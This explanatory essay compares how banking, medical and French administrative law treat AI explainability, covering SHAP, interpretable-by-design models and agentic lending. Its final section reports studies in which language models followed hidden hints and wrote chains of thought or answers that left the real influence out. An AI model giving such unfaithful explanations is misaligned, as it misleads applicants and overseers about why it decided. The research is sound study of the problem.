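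The replacement, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), treats explanation as one option among several. It says validators should assess a model's "conceptual soundness", which covers its design, assumptions and choice of data. They can do this for some models by evaluating the theory. For others, it may be more practical to measure how interpretable the model is or to compare it with different models. A bank could therefore benchmark its model against another without explaining either, although two models that agree may share the same mistake.

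The new guidance "does not set forth enforceable standards or prescriptive requirements", and examiners will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act if poor management of model risk leads to unsafe practices or violations of law. It is therefore a voluntary rule about process, aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

It also excludes generative AI, such as language models, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence, on the grounds that both are "novel and rapidly evolving". The agencies plan to request information about AI models, including these, according to KPMG's *Model Risk Management* (2026). Until they issue more specific guidance, a bank must decide under its general risk policies how well it needs to understand such systems.

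### Canada and the euro area

Canada is moving in the other direction. OSFI's *Guideline E-23*, from the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, takes effect on 1 May 2027 and applies to all federally regulated banks and insurers. Firms that commented on the draft wanted more guidance on explainability, and OSFI responded by adding some at each stage of a model's life:

- When proposing an AI model, its owner considers the "level of transparency and explainability required".
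- The institution's development standards include "explainability requirements, which may vary" with the model's purpose, its autonomy, other regulations and its potential impact on customers.
- An independent reviewer may check that outputs are "appropriately explainable".
- At deployment, the institution reviews these requirements and passes explanations on to the people who need them.

E-23 is a process rule under which each institution sets its own outcome. The bank in the loan example could decide that its scoring model must produce specific reasons for each refusal, while a model that forecasts demand for cash at branches needs only a chart of the main drivers. This flexibility is sensible, since a wrong cash forecast doesn't harm anyone the way a wrong refusal does. But E-23 has no minimum standard for "appropriately explainable". It also allows a bank to approve a model with known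 weaknesses if other safeguards compensate or the people responsible for the model justify its use.

The European Central Bank's guide to internal models is narrower and more demanding. It concerns the models that banks use to calculate their regulatory capital, the funds they must have available to absorb losses. With permission, a bank can use its own model to estimate the risk of its loans. A lower estimate generally means the bank needs less capital, so the supervisor has a strong reason to understand the model. The Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, warned in 2001 that a black box "not well understood by bank personnel" gives no confidence in a bank's estimates of default. The concern now applies to machine learning too, which the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo has already used to calculate capital for credit risk.

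In July 2025 the ECB (2025) clarified how banks may use machine learning in these models. The models must be "adequately explainable", with performance that "justifies their complexity". A June 2026 update to the guide kept the machine learning section, according to Management Solutions' *Updates to the supervisory guides on internal models (EGIM, EGAM and EGMA)* (2026).

The consultancy iason's *Argo Collection* (2025) describes the requirements in detail. When complexity makes a model harder to explain, the bank should use techniques that quantify how much each risk driver contributes, both overall and in individual cases. It must document its reasons for choosing those techniques and their limitations. At least once a year, its validation staff must assess whether the techniques are still adequate. Employees who want to override a model's rating should consult an explanation tool first.

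The annual assessment is valuable because it covers the explanation technique as well as the model. The car lenders that CFPB examiners criticised in January 2025 had not done a similar check, and E-23 doesn't explicitly require one.

The instruction to quantify contributions favours attribution methods. SHAP, for example, quantifies each input's contribution to the result for each applicant, and a bank can average these values over many applicants to see which inputs matter most overall. A bank could use another attribution method, but it would find it hard to comply using only counterfactuals. The ECB guide therefore combines outcome and process rules with this content requirement.

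### Why the guidance fits complex models badly

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues reviewed the model risk guidelines of five countries, including the 2011 American text and a draft of E-23. They think many of the provisions would be hard to meet with complex AI models, because they assume that people can follow how a model works. Senior managers are supposed to understand and challenge the model, developers to document its logic, and validators to judge whether that logic is sound. A deep neural network has thousands or more interacting parameters, and nobody can conclusively trace an output to particular combinations of inputs.

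Guidelines also require stricter checks for riskier models, and they rate a model as riskier if it is more complex or its use is more important. A bank that replaces a simple scorecard with a neural network will therefore face stricter checks and be less able to satisfy them. The paper calls it ironic that the guidelines "would make explainability more relevant for models that lack it". But this seems reasonable, since inspectors also check a chemical works more closely than a bakery, even though the chemical works is harder to inspect. The problem is that the guidelines don't specify what a bank should do if a model can't meet the stricter standard.

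Some requirements may conflict with accuracy. The paper cites a Dutch supervisory report on the rule that capital models' results should be "plausible and intuitive". Suppose a model correctly learns that borrowers with three credit cards default less often than borrowers with one. If the bank's staff can't think of a reason, the model's more accurate estimate might not satisfy the rule. But a supervisor has some reason to be wary, since a pattern nobody can explain may be a quirk of the data that won't last.

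These requirements are harder to meet when banks buy models from outside firms. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), cited by Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, half of the British financial firms that responded said that, because of third-party models, they only partly understood the AI technologies they used. The 2011 American guidance let banks rely more on indirect tests in such cases, such as changing the inputs and watching the output. The United Arab Emirates, by contrast, ruled that a bank must not consider a third-party model fit for purpose if it doesn't fully understand it. Read literally, this would exclude most commercial language models, since the firms that use them don't know how the developers trained them.

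It is also unclear when a self-updating model has become a new model that needs fresh validation. According to iason, the ECB guide at least requires a bank to define which updates count as changes and to monitor whether small automatic updates have added up to a material change.

### Accepting less explanation in return for safeguards

The paper mainly proposes that supervisors openly accept a trade-off between explainability and performance. They could start by making developers justify a complex model, for example by showing how much better it performs than simpler ones under widely different conditions. This step matters because, as the paper acknowledges, OSFI and the Global Risk Institute, a Canadian research body, found that complex models may not always predict better than interpretable ones.

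If the complex model is "unambiguously and significantly better", the supervisor could allow it even though it falls somewhat short of the explainability standard. In return, the bank would have to accept extra safeguards, such as frequent tests of whether the outputs remain stable, closer human oversight, and circuit breakers that automatically stop the model in extreme situations.

For capital models, Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest allowing complex AI only for certain types of risk, or applying a stricter output floor, which limits how far a bank's own model can reduce its capital requirement. Suppose the standard formula requires €100 million of capital for a loan portfolio, and the bank's model calculates €60 million. With a floor of 80% of the standard figure, the bank must hold €80 million. If the supervisor set the floor at 70% for models it understood, the bank could hold €10 million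 less by switching to one of those that also calculated €60 million. This would give banks a reason to use models the supervisor understands, without banning opaque ones or requiring a particular explanation technique.

This approach suits capital because the harm is financial and a larger reserve can absorb it. It would not tell a rejected applicant why the model turned her down. The paper notes that existing model risk guidelines don't explicitly cover firms' duties to customers, and argues that they should. Extending the waivers to those duties would be risky, because good average performance doesn't show that the bank treated a particular applicant correctly.

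The Financial Stability Institute doesn't make rules, and the paper represents only its authors' views. The paper's proposals would require supervisors to judge how large an explainability gap is and whether better performance makes up for it. According to the paper, supervisors will have to train their staff for this.

### How SHAP became customary

None of these banking texts requires SHAP, but many firms use it. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report that the Bank of England and FCA survey found that feature importance and SHAP were the most widely used explanation methods among British financial firms. Feature importance ranks inputs by how much they matter to a model overall. Practice varies, though, and the European Banking Authority's 2023 follow-up report on machine learning in capital models lists several measures that banks use, including counterfactual explanations.

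Researchers also treat SHAP as a standard tool. *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) describes it as "commonly used" and tests how consistent its explanations are in a model that predicts credit card defaults. *SHARC* (2026) applies it to models for regulatory capital.

SHAP is attractive because it works with any type of model, and the same calculation provides figures for one loan or a whole portfolio. Supervisors have probably reinforced its use. In July 2025 the International Association of Insurance Supervisors suggested that insurers could make the use of complex AI conditional on explainability tools "such as Shapley values or LIME". This wording allows other tools, but an insurer that wants to avoid an argument with its supervisor will presumably start with those named.

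Custom standardises explanations less than a method rule would. *When Does Shapley-Guided Ensembling Help?* (2026), a study of fraud detection, compared two fast SHAP algorithms, one for neural networks and one for models made of decision trees, with a slower algorithm that works on any model. Using 200 cases, it found only moderate agreement and concluded that the algorithms are "not interchangeable". Two banks could therefore both report SHAP values and still disagree about why the same transaction looked suspicious. No supervisor has settled which algorithm or background set banks should use, whereas the Federal Reserve Board specified comparison groups for American scorecards in 1982.

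The same study shows how a customary method can be treated as meeting requirements that it doesn't address. It argues that SHAP outputs help a bank to meet three demands of the 2011 American guidance: conceptual soundness, outcomes analysis and an account of the model's limitations. For soundness, it reports that when the researchers removed the group of inputs that SHAP ranked highest, the model's score for distinguishing fraud from genuine transactions fell by 0.0294, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. This is decent evidence that the model needed those inputs. But the study also calls them "causally consistent with fraud", and an input that merely accompanies fraud would pass the same test.

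The claim about outcomes analysis, which compares a model's predictions with what happened, is weaker. A SHAP chart shows which inputs led to a prediction, and it looks equally convincing whether or not the prediction came true. An examiner who accepted the chart as outcomes analysis would miss the error in the earlier example, where the model predicted that 2% of borrowers would default and 6% did.

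### Recommendations that a doctor can check

Unusually, American medical law encourages explanations by offering an exemption from device rules. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes some software that supports clinical decisions from the legal definition of a medical device, and so from the rules of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for devices. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains that the software must meet four conditions. One is that it doesn't analyse medical images or certain signals, such as those from a diagnostic device.

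The condition on explanation, in the statute as quoted by the law firm Hooper Lundy, is that the developer must intend the software to let a health professional "independently review the basis" for its recommendations. This is meant to keep the professional from "rely[ing] primarily" on the software when diagnosing or treating a patient. The rule specifies an outcome, and a developer that can't meet it may still sell the software as a regulated device. Doctors can therefore still use opaque models that the FDA supervises in other ways.

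Suppose a program recommends a lower dose of a drug because a patient's kidneys work poorly. If it shows the test result and the dosing guideline, the doctor can check both and reach her own conclusion. Now suppose a neural network makes the same recommendation from 300 items in the patient's record, and its SHAP values are largest for kidney function, then age. These values show the doctor which inputs most affected the recommendation, but not the medical reasoning or evidence for a lower dose, which are arguably part of the recommendation's "basis".

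The FDA's guidance on the statute fits this reading. According to the National Law Review, it recommends that the software or its labelling state the intended use, users and patients, identify the medical information the software needs as input, and describe in plain language how the developer built and validated the algorithm. For each patient, the software should present relevant information, including what is unknown, so that the doctor can apply her own judgement. These recommendations amount to a non-binding content rule that gives developers some idea of how to achieve the outcome the statute requires.

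The FDA revised its *Clinical Decision Support Software* guidance on 6 January 2026, replacing a 2022 version, and issued the current text on 29 January. Under the earlier approach, software outside the device rules could only offer a list of treatments. Hooper Lundy reports that the agency will now generally not enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, as long as only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. This makes the explanation more important, because the doctor no longer sees alternatives that might prompt her to question the recommendation.

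The revision also changed how the FDA treats urgent decisions. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the FDA now holds that a doctor may be unable to review the basis of a recommendation independently if the software is for "time-critical" use. An explanation that is adequate when a doctor plans next month's treatment could therefore be inadequate in an emergency. A rule that only named a technique would not account for this difference. However, the FDA has not defined "time-critical", so developers have to guess whether the term applies to their product.

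### Labels for predictive tools in health records

A separate American rule gave hospitals information about the predictive tools in their electronic health records. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs the certification programme for health record software, finalised the rule in late 2023. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) calls it the first federal transparency requirement for predictive AI in certified health records.

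From January 2025, a developer whose certified software offered such a tool had to make 31 "source attributes" available to users. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), these covered who built and funded the tool, its intended patients, its known risks, its training data, how well it performed and how the developer would maintain it. Developers also had to manage the risks of their tools, so the rule combined content with process. In a comment to ONC, the California Attorney General (2026) likened the attributes to a nutrition label. The comparison is apt because the attributes described the product in general. A doctor could learn from them that a developer had never tested its sepsis warning on children, but not why the warning had sounded for a particular patient.

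ONC has now repealed both parts. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability* reports that, in proposing the repeal, ONC cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility and the White House's policy of deregulating AI. The first reason has some weight, because a busy doctor may never open a list of 31 attributes. But the label could also help a hospital decide whether to buy or keep a tool, and clinical utility is a poor measure of that benefit. The saving reported in Pennic (2026), *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, comes from the whole rule, which removes 14 of the programme's 60 certification criteria and revises others.

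The repeal is in the ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), which generally takes effect 60 days after its publication on 28 October, so the labels should stop being mandatory on 27 December 2026. After that, a hospital that wants the same information will have to ask the developer for it in negotiations.

Unlike the banking texts, neither medical rule pushes firms towards SHAP. A developer could fill in all 31 attributes without explaining any prediction, and most of the information the FDA recommends cannot come from any attribution technique.

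### The texts compared

| Text | Kind of rule | Audience | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US model risk guidance, 2011 | Process | Bank managers, validators, examiners | Replaced in April 2026 |
| US model risk guidance, 2026 | Process, voluntary | Bank managers, validators, examiners | Current, excludes generative and agentic AI |
| Canada's Guideline E-23 | Process, with an outcome that each institution sets | Internal reviewers, model users, OSFI | Takes effect on 1 May 2027 |
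| ECB guide, machine learning section | Outcome and process, with content that favours feature attribution | Bank staff, ECB | Current, kept in the June 2026 update |
| 21st Century Cures Act test | Outcome, as a condition of exemption | Health professionals | In force |
| FDA decision-support guidance | Content, recommended | Health professionals | Current version dates from 29 January 2026 |
| US health-records rule | Content and process | Doctors, hospitals | Repealed, with effect from 27 December 2026 |

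## Should the law require models that are understandable by design?

Bank supervisors and medical regulators mostly let firms use any type of model, although some make opaque ones harder to deploy. A law could go further and require models that are interpretable by design. This would be the strictest kind of method rule, because it would govern how a firm makes its decisions as well as how it explains them.

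### Rudin's case against explained black boxes

Rudin's best-known objection to post-hoc explanations is that they can't be perfectly faithful to the models they explain. She also thinks complicated models cause problems in practice, even when they come with a good explanation. Her main example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions.

COMPAS needs more than 130 factors, which people enter by hand. Rudin points out that if they mistype 1% of the entries, more than half of all surveys will contain a mistake. For 130 entries, the share is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73%, compared with about 3% for a model with three inputs. COMPAS also ignores how serious the current offence is, so judges have to consider that separately, and Rudin suspects that many don't know this. If judges could see the calculation, they would notice the omission.

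She compares COMPAS with a model that an algorithm learned from data and that consists of three rules. It predicts an arrest within two years for:

- men aged 18 to 20
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences
- anyone with more than three prior offences

It predicts no arrest for everyone else. On data from Broward County, Florida, the two models had similar rates of true and false alarms. The short list also makes it obvious that the model uses sex, which a defence lawyer might want to challenge.

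Rudin rejects the common belief that simpler models are generally less accurate, at least for data in tables with meaningful inputs. She worked on a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, where the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Being able to interpret the results helped the team more than the choice of algorithm, because it revealed problems in the data that they could correct.

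Rudin argues that courts pay for COMPAS despite how well simple models perform because a company can charge for predictions from a secret model but can hardly charge for three rules that anyone can copy. She doesn't expect the market to correct this, so she proposes two possible duties. The stronger duty is that, for certain high-stakes decisions, "no black box should be deployed" if an interpretable model performs equally well. The weaker duty would require an organisation that introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. This is closer to a process rule, since the organisation must try the alternative but may still reject it.

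Rudin's definition of a black box covers models that are secret as well as models that are too complicated to understand. COMPAS is secret, but its documentation suggests that people could understand the model if the company published it, so a law that regulated only complexity would not cover COMPAS.

### Two courts that excluded self-learning systems

No court has adopted Rudin's proposal, but two have ruled out some models partly because people could not explain what they did.

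An EU directive lets national authorities screen air passengers' booking data for possible terrorists and serious criminals, using databases or "pre-determined" criteria. In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), the CJEU held that the word "pre-determined" rules out "the use of artificial intelligence technology in self-learning systems" that can change the criteria or their weights "without human intervention or review".

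The Court also reasoned that officials must check each match individually before they pass it on, and that this check could become pointless if nobody can tell why the program flagged the passenger. The passenger might also lose her right to an effective remedy, because she couldn't show that the match was discriminatory.

These two reasons exclude different things. The first applies to a system that keeps rewriting its own criteria, but doesn't obviously apply to a neural network that engineers train once, freeze and submit for approval. The second applies to the frozen network too, because it is just as opaque. CERRE read the judgment broadly in 2022, concluding that machine learning was "off the table" for detecting terrorists. *A Directive altered beyond recognition*, a commentary on the case, describes the passage as limiting the use of self-learning algorithms to develop the criteria.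 On any of these readings, officials could presumably still write a short list of rules. If an algorithm learned the list instead, and officials reviewed and finalized it before use, neither of the Court's reasons would exclude it, though CERRE's reading might.

The judgment does not require authorities to publish the criteria. During the administrative procedure, they can keep the criteria from the passenger as long as she can understand enough about how the criteria and programs work to decide whether to sue. If she sues, the court must be able to examine them. She must be able to examine them too, unless state security is at risk.

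France's Constitutional Council had set a similar limit in decision 2018-765 DC of 12 June 2018. It upheld a law that let public bodies make individual decisions by algorithm alone, but it required the body responsible to master the algorithm and its changes well enough to explain, "in detail and in an intelligible form", how it was applied to the person. The Council concluded that an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the body's "control and validation" can't be the sole basis of a decision.

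The French ruling is narrower in one respect, because a public body may still use a self-learning system as an aid if a person actually makes the decision. The CJEU excluded such systems even though an official reviews every match. But the Council also ruled that a public body may not base a decision on an algorithm alone if it can't disclose how the algorithm works without revealing a legally protected secret. A French authority therefore couldn't fully automate decisions with a score as secret as COMPAS.

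### Parameters and weights in French administrative law

The French code on relations between the public and the administration lets people ask for the rules behind an algorithm that a public body used to decide their case. The Journal officiel de la République française's *Décret no 2017-330 du 14 mars 2017* (2017) lists what the body must then disclose:

- how, and how much, the algorithm contributed to the decision
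- the data it processed and their sources
- the parameters and, "le cas échéant" (where applicable), their weights, as applied to the person's situation
- the operations it carried out

This is a content rule, but it suits some models much better than others. A body that uses a scorecard can fill in all four items on one page. If it uses a neural network with ten million weights, it could print them all without telling anyone anything useful, or it could argue that no weights are "applicable" because no single weight belongs to income or age. The decree doesn't ban the network or specify which of these answers is acceptable.

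French public bodies must tell people when they have used an algorithm, and since July 2020 a fully automated decision without this notice has been void. Official guidance from 2020, data.gouv.fr's *Fiche pratique : l'obligation de mention explicite*, counts even an Excel workbook or a paper scoring grid as an algorithm.

In practice the French rules have achieved little. *L'ineffectivité du droit d'accès à l'information sur les algorithmes* (Ducros, Zimmer and colleagues, 2025) examined 163 rulings from June 2022 to August 2024 in which someone relied on the code's article on algorithms. The argument succeeded in only one. Almost all the cases concerned demands to repay social benefits, and claimants suspected that a risk score had singled them out for inspection. Courts usually replied that the algorithm only selected the file and that an official made the decision.

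The researchers also tested access rights, including the GDPR's, by asking public and private organisations about fourteen algorithms. They received six substantive replies, and only the public employment service disclosed anything. It sent the source code of a tool that prioritises jobseekers' emails. A disclosure rule that fits simple models is evidently not enough to make public bodies open, since even a request about a metro turnstile produced no disclosure.

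### How much accuracy would the rule cost?

Predictive models have improved a great deal since Rudin wrote in 2018. The benchmark *TabArena* (2025) compares methods on 51 datasets in table form and gives each method an Elo rating, as in chess. In June 2025, tuned linear models, which add up weighted inputs much as a scorecard does, scored 919. LightGBM, which combines many decision trees, scored 1,532. By the usual Elo formula, a 613-point gap means LightGBM should beat the linear models in about 97 of 100 comparisons.

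The leading models have since moved further ahead. Tabular foundation models, which are large neural networks trained in advance to make predictions from new tables, now hold the top places. In September 2026, *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reported a model of this type in first place. In the November standings in *TabAbax* (2026), another one, Kumo-Tabular, scored 1,957 and the older TabPFN-2.6 scored 1,577, so Kumo-Tabular should beat it about nine times in ten.

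These ratings show how often one method beats another, but a bank also needs to know by how much. They also compare the best complex models with the simplest interpretable ones. A generalised additive model is more flexible than a scorecard because it draws a curve for each input and adds up the results. For example, an applicant could lose few points for debt up to £5,000 and many more for debt above that. People can still read each curve on a chart.

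Models that are understandable by design are sometimes about as accurate as complex ones. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) tested an explainable boosting machine, which is one such model, on survey data about heart disease. In the main comparison it scored 0.8430, while the leading complex models scored between 0.8430 and 0.8440. It took a tenth of a second to make predictions for 88,413 people, compared with about 19 minutes for the most accurate model.

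On other data, interpretable models are still less accurate. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) presents CALM, an additive model in which an input's curve can change under stated conditions. For example, debt could have one curve for people with steady jobs and another for everyone else. CALM closed a median of 37% of the accuracy gap between plain additive models and XGBoost, a popular tree-based method, when predicting quantities, and 31% when predicting categories. On bicycle-hire data, the standard version closed 62% of the gap with about five conditions, and a deeper version closed 85% with about ten. Accuracy and simplicity trade off here, so a legislator would have to decide how many conditions a person can follow.

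Naming one interpretable model in a statute would also be unwise. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) tested sixteen interpretable methods on 216 datasets. Explainable boosting machines and a method that searches for a formula both did well at predicting quantities. Methods that minimise the number of rules or terms took significantly longer to train.

The heart disease figures also show why Rudin's phrase "the same level of performance" needs a number. Read strictly, it would allow the most accurate black box, which was ahead by 0.001. The researchers had decided in advance to ignore differences smaller than 0.005, and under that margin the black box would be unlawful. Rudin describes a similar choice inside the algorithms that build simple models. They look for the model that minimises

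share of cases misclassified + λ × size of the model

If λ is 0.01, the algorithm trades one percentage point of accuracy on the training data for one fewer rule. An analyst normally chooses this trade-off for one model, but a legal margin would set a similar trade-off for a whole industry.

How much accuracy the law should give up for interpretability depends on who is harmed by the extra errors. Suppose a bank receives 100,000 applications, and switching to an interpretable model makes it refuse 300 more people who would have repaid. Everyone it refuses could then follow the calculation, but those 300 would probably prefer the loan. CERRE reported in 2022 that the European Commission had not proposed explanations of individual results for all high-risk systems, partly because it did not want to prejudge trade-offs of this kind.

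### Simple models can be opaque too

Critics also doubt that interpretable models improve understanding enough to justify their drawbacks. *No silver bullet* argues that people can't reliably find good explanations even by reading a decision tree, because the path through the tree may include conditions that made no difference to the result.

Suppose a bank's decision tree first checks whether an applicant earns less than £35,000, then whether she has held her account for two years. It refuses newer customers with debts above £8,000 and older customers with debts above £10,000. The applicant earns £30,000, owes £12,000 and opened her account last year. Her path through the tree contains three reasons for refusal: low income, a new account and high debt. But the bank would have refused her even with an older account, so the second reason is redundant. According to *No silver bullet*, software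 can remove such reasons efficiently for decision trees, but the law would have to require the bank to use it. A law that requires a simple model would therefore still need a rule about what the refusal letter must include.

*Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that decision trees also become large and cumbersome when there are many inputs. A bank could hide complexity in the inputs too. For example, a scorecard might have only four inputs, one of which is a "spending stability index" that a neural network calculates from two years of transactions. The scorecard would be easy to follow, but nobody could explain why an applicant's index was 0.41. A workable rule would have to cover how the bank calculates its inputs. Rudin's claims about accuracy assume that the inputs are meaningful.

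The accuracy argument is stronger in medicine because of the stakes. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* cites the view that doctors must use whatever technology gives patients the best results on average, even if it is opaque. This is a good objection to requiring interpretable models in every case, but a weaker one to Rudin's conditional duty, which allows a black box that performs better.

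However, a model that does better in tests may not do better in use. Rudin describes a neural network that relied on the word "portable" in X-ray images. The word indicated the type of machine and did not directly describe the patient's body, so the network could fail at a hospital with different equipment. She thinks an interpretable model would have exposed the problem, though she concedes a post-hoc explanation would have exposed it too.

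### Where the rule is practical and where it is a ban

A duty to use interpretable models is most practical where the data fit in a table, the inputs mean something to people and simple models perform nearly as well as the best available. Many decisions about loans, bail and benefits meet these conditions. Lenders have used scorecards for decades, and a public body that calculates a benefit from rules in a statute has little reason to use anything else. Rudin's conditional duty could work here if the regulator specified the margin, the test data and who must look for the simpler model. Rudin assigns that task to the seller of the black box, but she acknowledges that many organisations lack staff who can build interpretable models.

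The duty would cost more for models with a thousand interacting variables, like those some American car lenders use. A lender might have to drop most of the variables, and its losses would depend on how much those variables had contributed. The weaker duty to report is useful here because the regulator would learn how large the gap is before forbidding anything.

For images and free text, a flat requirement would amount to a ban on most current systems, since nobody can follow millions of calculations on pixels or words. The conditional duty would change nothing if no interpretable model performs as well, because it would then allow the black box. Rudin accepts that deep learning brought major gains in computer vision, but she argues that designers can build some interpretability into image models without losing accuracy. She also warns that applying the stronger duty too broadly could discourage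 companies from building useful systems.

Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, thinks the spread of language models has left many fields without the choice Rudin offered: "One cannot replace an LLM with a decision tree." He proposes dividing the work between two models. In a benefits case, a language model would read the claimant's documents and extract facts such as her income and residence. A Bayesian network, a diagram of factors and the probabilities that link them, would then assess her eligibility, and she could challenge any step in that assessment.

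A law could require this arrangement without banning language models, but only the second stage would be interpretable. If the language model misread a payslip, the network would reason correctly from the wrong income. Leonelli's network would catch some mistakes by checking the extracted facts for consistency, but he describes translating text into facts as an unsolved problem.

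## What happens to each kind of rule when model designs change?

A bank can replace its scoring model in a few months, while a statute may stay in force for decades. Suppose the bank that refused the applicant at 540 points uses five model designs in turn under the same law, while she still earns £30,000 and owes £12,000. For each design, the bank has to work out what counts as a "factor", whether a technique named in the law still runs on the model, and whether the technique's result still means anything.

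### One applicant, five designs

In an additive scorecard, each factor is a line on the card. Computing its SHAP value takes one subtraction and one multiplication, which anyone can check on paper. Evite, Svetlova and Bucur (2025) note in *Trade-offs in Financial AI* that such models remain common in regulated lending because they are easy to audit.

Suppose the bank then switches to boosted trees, a model made of hundreds of small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. A factor is still a column in a table, with a name the applicant would recognise, but explaining a decision takes much more computation. An exact Shapley calculation covers 2ⁿ combinations of *n* inputs, or 1,048,576 combinations for 20 inputs. With a background set of 100 reference applicants, the bank would need about 105 million runs of the model to explain one refusal, which would take 29 hours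 at 1,000 runs a second. Software for tree models avoids this by working directly from the branches, but this method only works for trees.

Extra columns also make the values harder to use. Suppose the bank records credit use in ten slightly different ways and the model relies on all ten equally. If credit use lowered an applicant's score by 40 points, each column accounts for about 4 points, and a minor factor that lowered her score by 5 points ranks above all ten. A letter listing the top four factors could then omit credit use, the most important one. The bank can add the ten columns' values together, but then it is deciding what counts as one factor, and a rule that only names SHAP gives no guidance on that.

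A deep network can take raw data, such as the 1,500 payments that passed through the applicant's account in two years. A single payment, such as £38.20 on 14 March, is no use as a reason, so the bank has to sort the payments into groups such as salary, rent and gambling before it can explain anything. Twelve groups make only 4,096 combinations, which is few enough to compute. But the bank chose the groups, and the network may have learned a pattern that doesn't match them. To measure the effect of salary, SHAP also has to combine the applicant's salary payments with another customer's rent and shopping. The resulting account history may not resemble any real customer's, and the network's score for it may be unreliable.

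A language model can read the whole application file, including payslips and a letter from the applicant's employer. Its inputs are words, or fragments of words. A file of 1,000 words has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations, a number with 302 digits, so no computer will ever calculate exact Shapley values by trying them all. The bank could estimate the values from a few thousand random combinations. It could also divide the file into 20 passages, which brings the number of combinations back to about a million, but running the model on all of them would still take 12 days at one second per run.

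Even a good estimate of a word's Shapley value may be hard for an applicant to interpret. Removing "not" from "I have not missed a payment" reverses the sentence's meaning. The Shapley value for "not" averages the word's effect on the model's output across many versions of the text with words missing. The value also doesn't show what the model associated with a word. A large negative value for an applicant's surname could reflect the ethnic background that the model linked to it.

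Counterfactuals are more likely than attributions to remain usable when model designs change, because the bank can still change the income to £45,000 and run the model again. But it must also change the payslips and bank statements to match, or the model might refuse the loan because the file is inconsistent.

An agent adds another problem because it chooses its own evidence. Suppose it reads the file, looks up the applicant's employer in a company register, finds that the employer filed its accounts late, and refuses the loan. The late accounts may have been decisive, but they were not in the application. If the agent never looked up the reference applicants' employers, the background set has no values for this factor that SHAP could use. At an income of £45,000, the agent might not have checked the register. The bank can rerun the process with the higher income, but the agent may take a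 different route each time. If it approves the loan in 13 runs out of 20, the bank can't truthfully write that £45,000 would have been enough.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* proposes keeping a "decision–action lineage" for such systems, a record of each step from the source data to the final effect. It also distinguishes the model's output, the agent's decision and the agent's action. Here the output might be a comment that the employer looks unstable, the decision is the refusal, and the action is the message that closes the application. The record would show where the late accounts came from, but not whether the refusal depended on them.

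### The chain of thought as an explanation

Many language models write intermediate text, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A bank might hope to send this text to the applicant as an explanation, since it is in plain language and requires no separate technique.

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) gives a simple account of when this would work. Reasoning is faithful when information passes from the prompt to the chain of thought and from there to the answer. If some of it bypasses the chain of thought, the reasoning is unfaithful, and the text can look convincing without having produced the answer.

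In 2023, Turpin and colleagues rearranged multiple-choice questions so that the correct option was always in the same position. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, recount that GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that position even when it was wrong, and that accuracy fell by as much as 36%. In their explanations, the models never mentioned the position and instead justified whichever option they had chosen.

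Those models are long obsolete, but *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) found the same problem in models trained to reason at length. Chen and colleagues added six kinds of hint, such as an expert's supposed opinion or an answer from an illicit source, to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the chain of thought mentioned it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. The chains that left out the hint were longer than those that mentioned it, so a detailed account is no more reliable than a brief one. When further training rewarded the models for exploiting hints, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

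A loan file contains plenty of material that could act as a hint. For example, if the file shows that the bank refused the applicant last year, the model might base its new refusal on that but write an explanation about her debt.

Young repeated the experiment with 498 questions on 12 models whose weights anyone can download. The share of hints that models mentioned ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and depended more on how developers had trained the model than on its size. Models were least likely to mention hints about an earlier answer, at 35.5%, and these hints most resemble last year's refusal.

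An applicant would probably see only the final answer, though, and that is less revealing than the reasoning before it. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, searched both texts for words related to the hint in 10,506 cases where a model had followed a misleading one:

| Where the hint appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Reasoning and answer | 32.4% |
| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
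| Neither | 11.8% |

DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale had the best rate in the first study, but in 92.5% of its cases in this one, the hint appeared in the reasoning and not in the answer. A regulator who tested the reasoning would rate this model highly, while applicants would get letters that left out the real influence. Keyword searching is a crude method, and Young reports that different ways of judging the same cases produced overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, but the gap between the reasoning and the answers is much larger.

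Some researchers think hint experiments make chains of thought look worse than they are. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) argues that these experiments count incomplete explanations as unfaithful, when any short text must omit most of what happens in a large network. It found that models mentioned hints far more often when they had room to write more, up to 90% of the time in some settings. This is a reasonable defence of using chains of thought as evidence, but a weaker defence of a refusal letter, because US credit law forbids lenders to omit a principal reason, and a hint that changed the decision would surely be one.

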